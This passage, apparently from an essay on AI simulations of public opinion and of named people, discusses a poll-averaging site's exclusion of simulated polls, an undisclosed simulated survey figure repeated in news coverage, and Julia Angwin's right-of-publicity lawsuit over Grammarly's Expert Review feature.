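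50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, decided after the Axios story to exclude simulated polls, including those that mix real and simulated respondents. It accepts that simulations can be useful and may become very accurate. One of its reasons for excluding them is that the margin of error doesn't measure a simulation's accuracy. A poll of $n$ randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ when opinion is evenly divided, which is 3 points for 1,000 people and 0.4 points for 50,000. Simulating 50,000 respondents also gives 0.4 points, but that figure measures only how precisely the user knows the model's answer, which could still be 12 points off however many respondents are simulated. 50+1 also worries about a feedback loop in which simulations learn from polls that already contain simulated answers.

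Not every story that used the numbers carries the correction. Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (31 March 2026) reports that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, attributes the figure to the non-profit, and doesn't mention Aaru or simulation. A disclosure is useful only if it appears with the figure, and people repeat figures more readily than notes on method.

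In July the same campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) gives the dates, the sample and the margin of error, and reports that 77% thought maternal health in America needs to improve. Thirteen of fifteen policy proposals had the support of at least 80%. The questions differ too much to compare the results directly with Aaru's, but both show broad support for action. The simulation may therefore have been roughly right about that support, but Heartland Forward still had no grounds in March for saying that Americans had told it this.

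### Julia Angwin's advice

In August 2025, the writing service Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying users comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the journalist Julia Angwin filed against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, users saw the words "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and then suggestions such as "Lead with personal stake". She alleges that the company never asked her or hundreds of others for permission, and that she learned that it was using her name from another journalist's article. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the tool also used the identities of dead academics.

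Grammarly stated in a disclaimer that references to experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement" by them, according to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. Angwin's complaint nevertheless alleges that Grammarly designed the tool to make customers think the experts were involved. Salkin's point about audiences applies here, because a user who sees a famous editor's name beside her paragraph may treat the comment as the editor's despite the disclaimer.

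Angwin thought the advice was bad. Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* quotes her as saying the edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex". Her legal claims rest instead on the right of publicity, which in New York and California restricts the commercial use of a person's name without consent. Under the Californian rule as the complaint sets it out, she has to show that the company used her identity to its advantage, without consent, and injured her by doing so. She doesn't have to show that the imitation was inaccurate, so if she is right about the law, a tool that gave exactly the advice she would have given could still have violated her rights.

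These are allegations, and Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the filing but no ruling. Superhuman apologised and withdrew the feature. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit*, the company promised a new version that would give experts "real control" over whether and how it represents them.

Consent of that kind would solve much of the problem for a named person. Ann could authorise a twin to vote for her on a residents' committee, much as she might appoint a proxy, and it would then have authority to express a view, whether or not it had one. She would need to know what the twin was saying and be able to withdraw it, since agreeing to an interview doesn't mean she has agreed to every sentence a model later writes in her name. No such arrangement is available for "a nurse", "a small employer" or "a Black woman", because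 no one could give permission on behalf of everyone the label covers. The right of publicity doesn't help either, since it protects names and likenesses and these prompts use nobody's.
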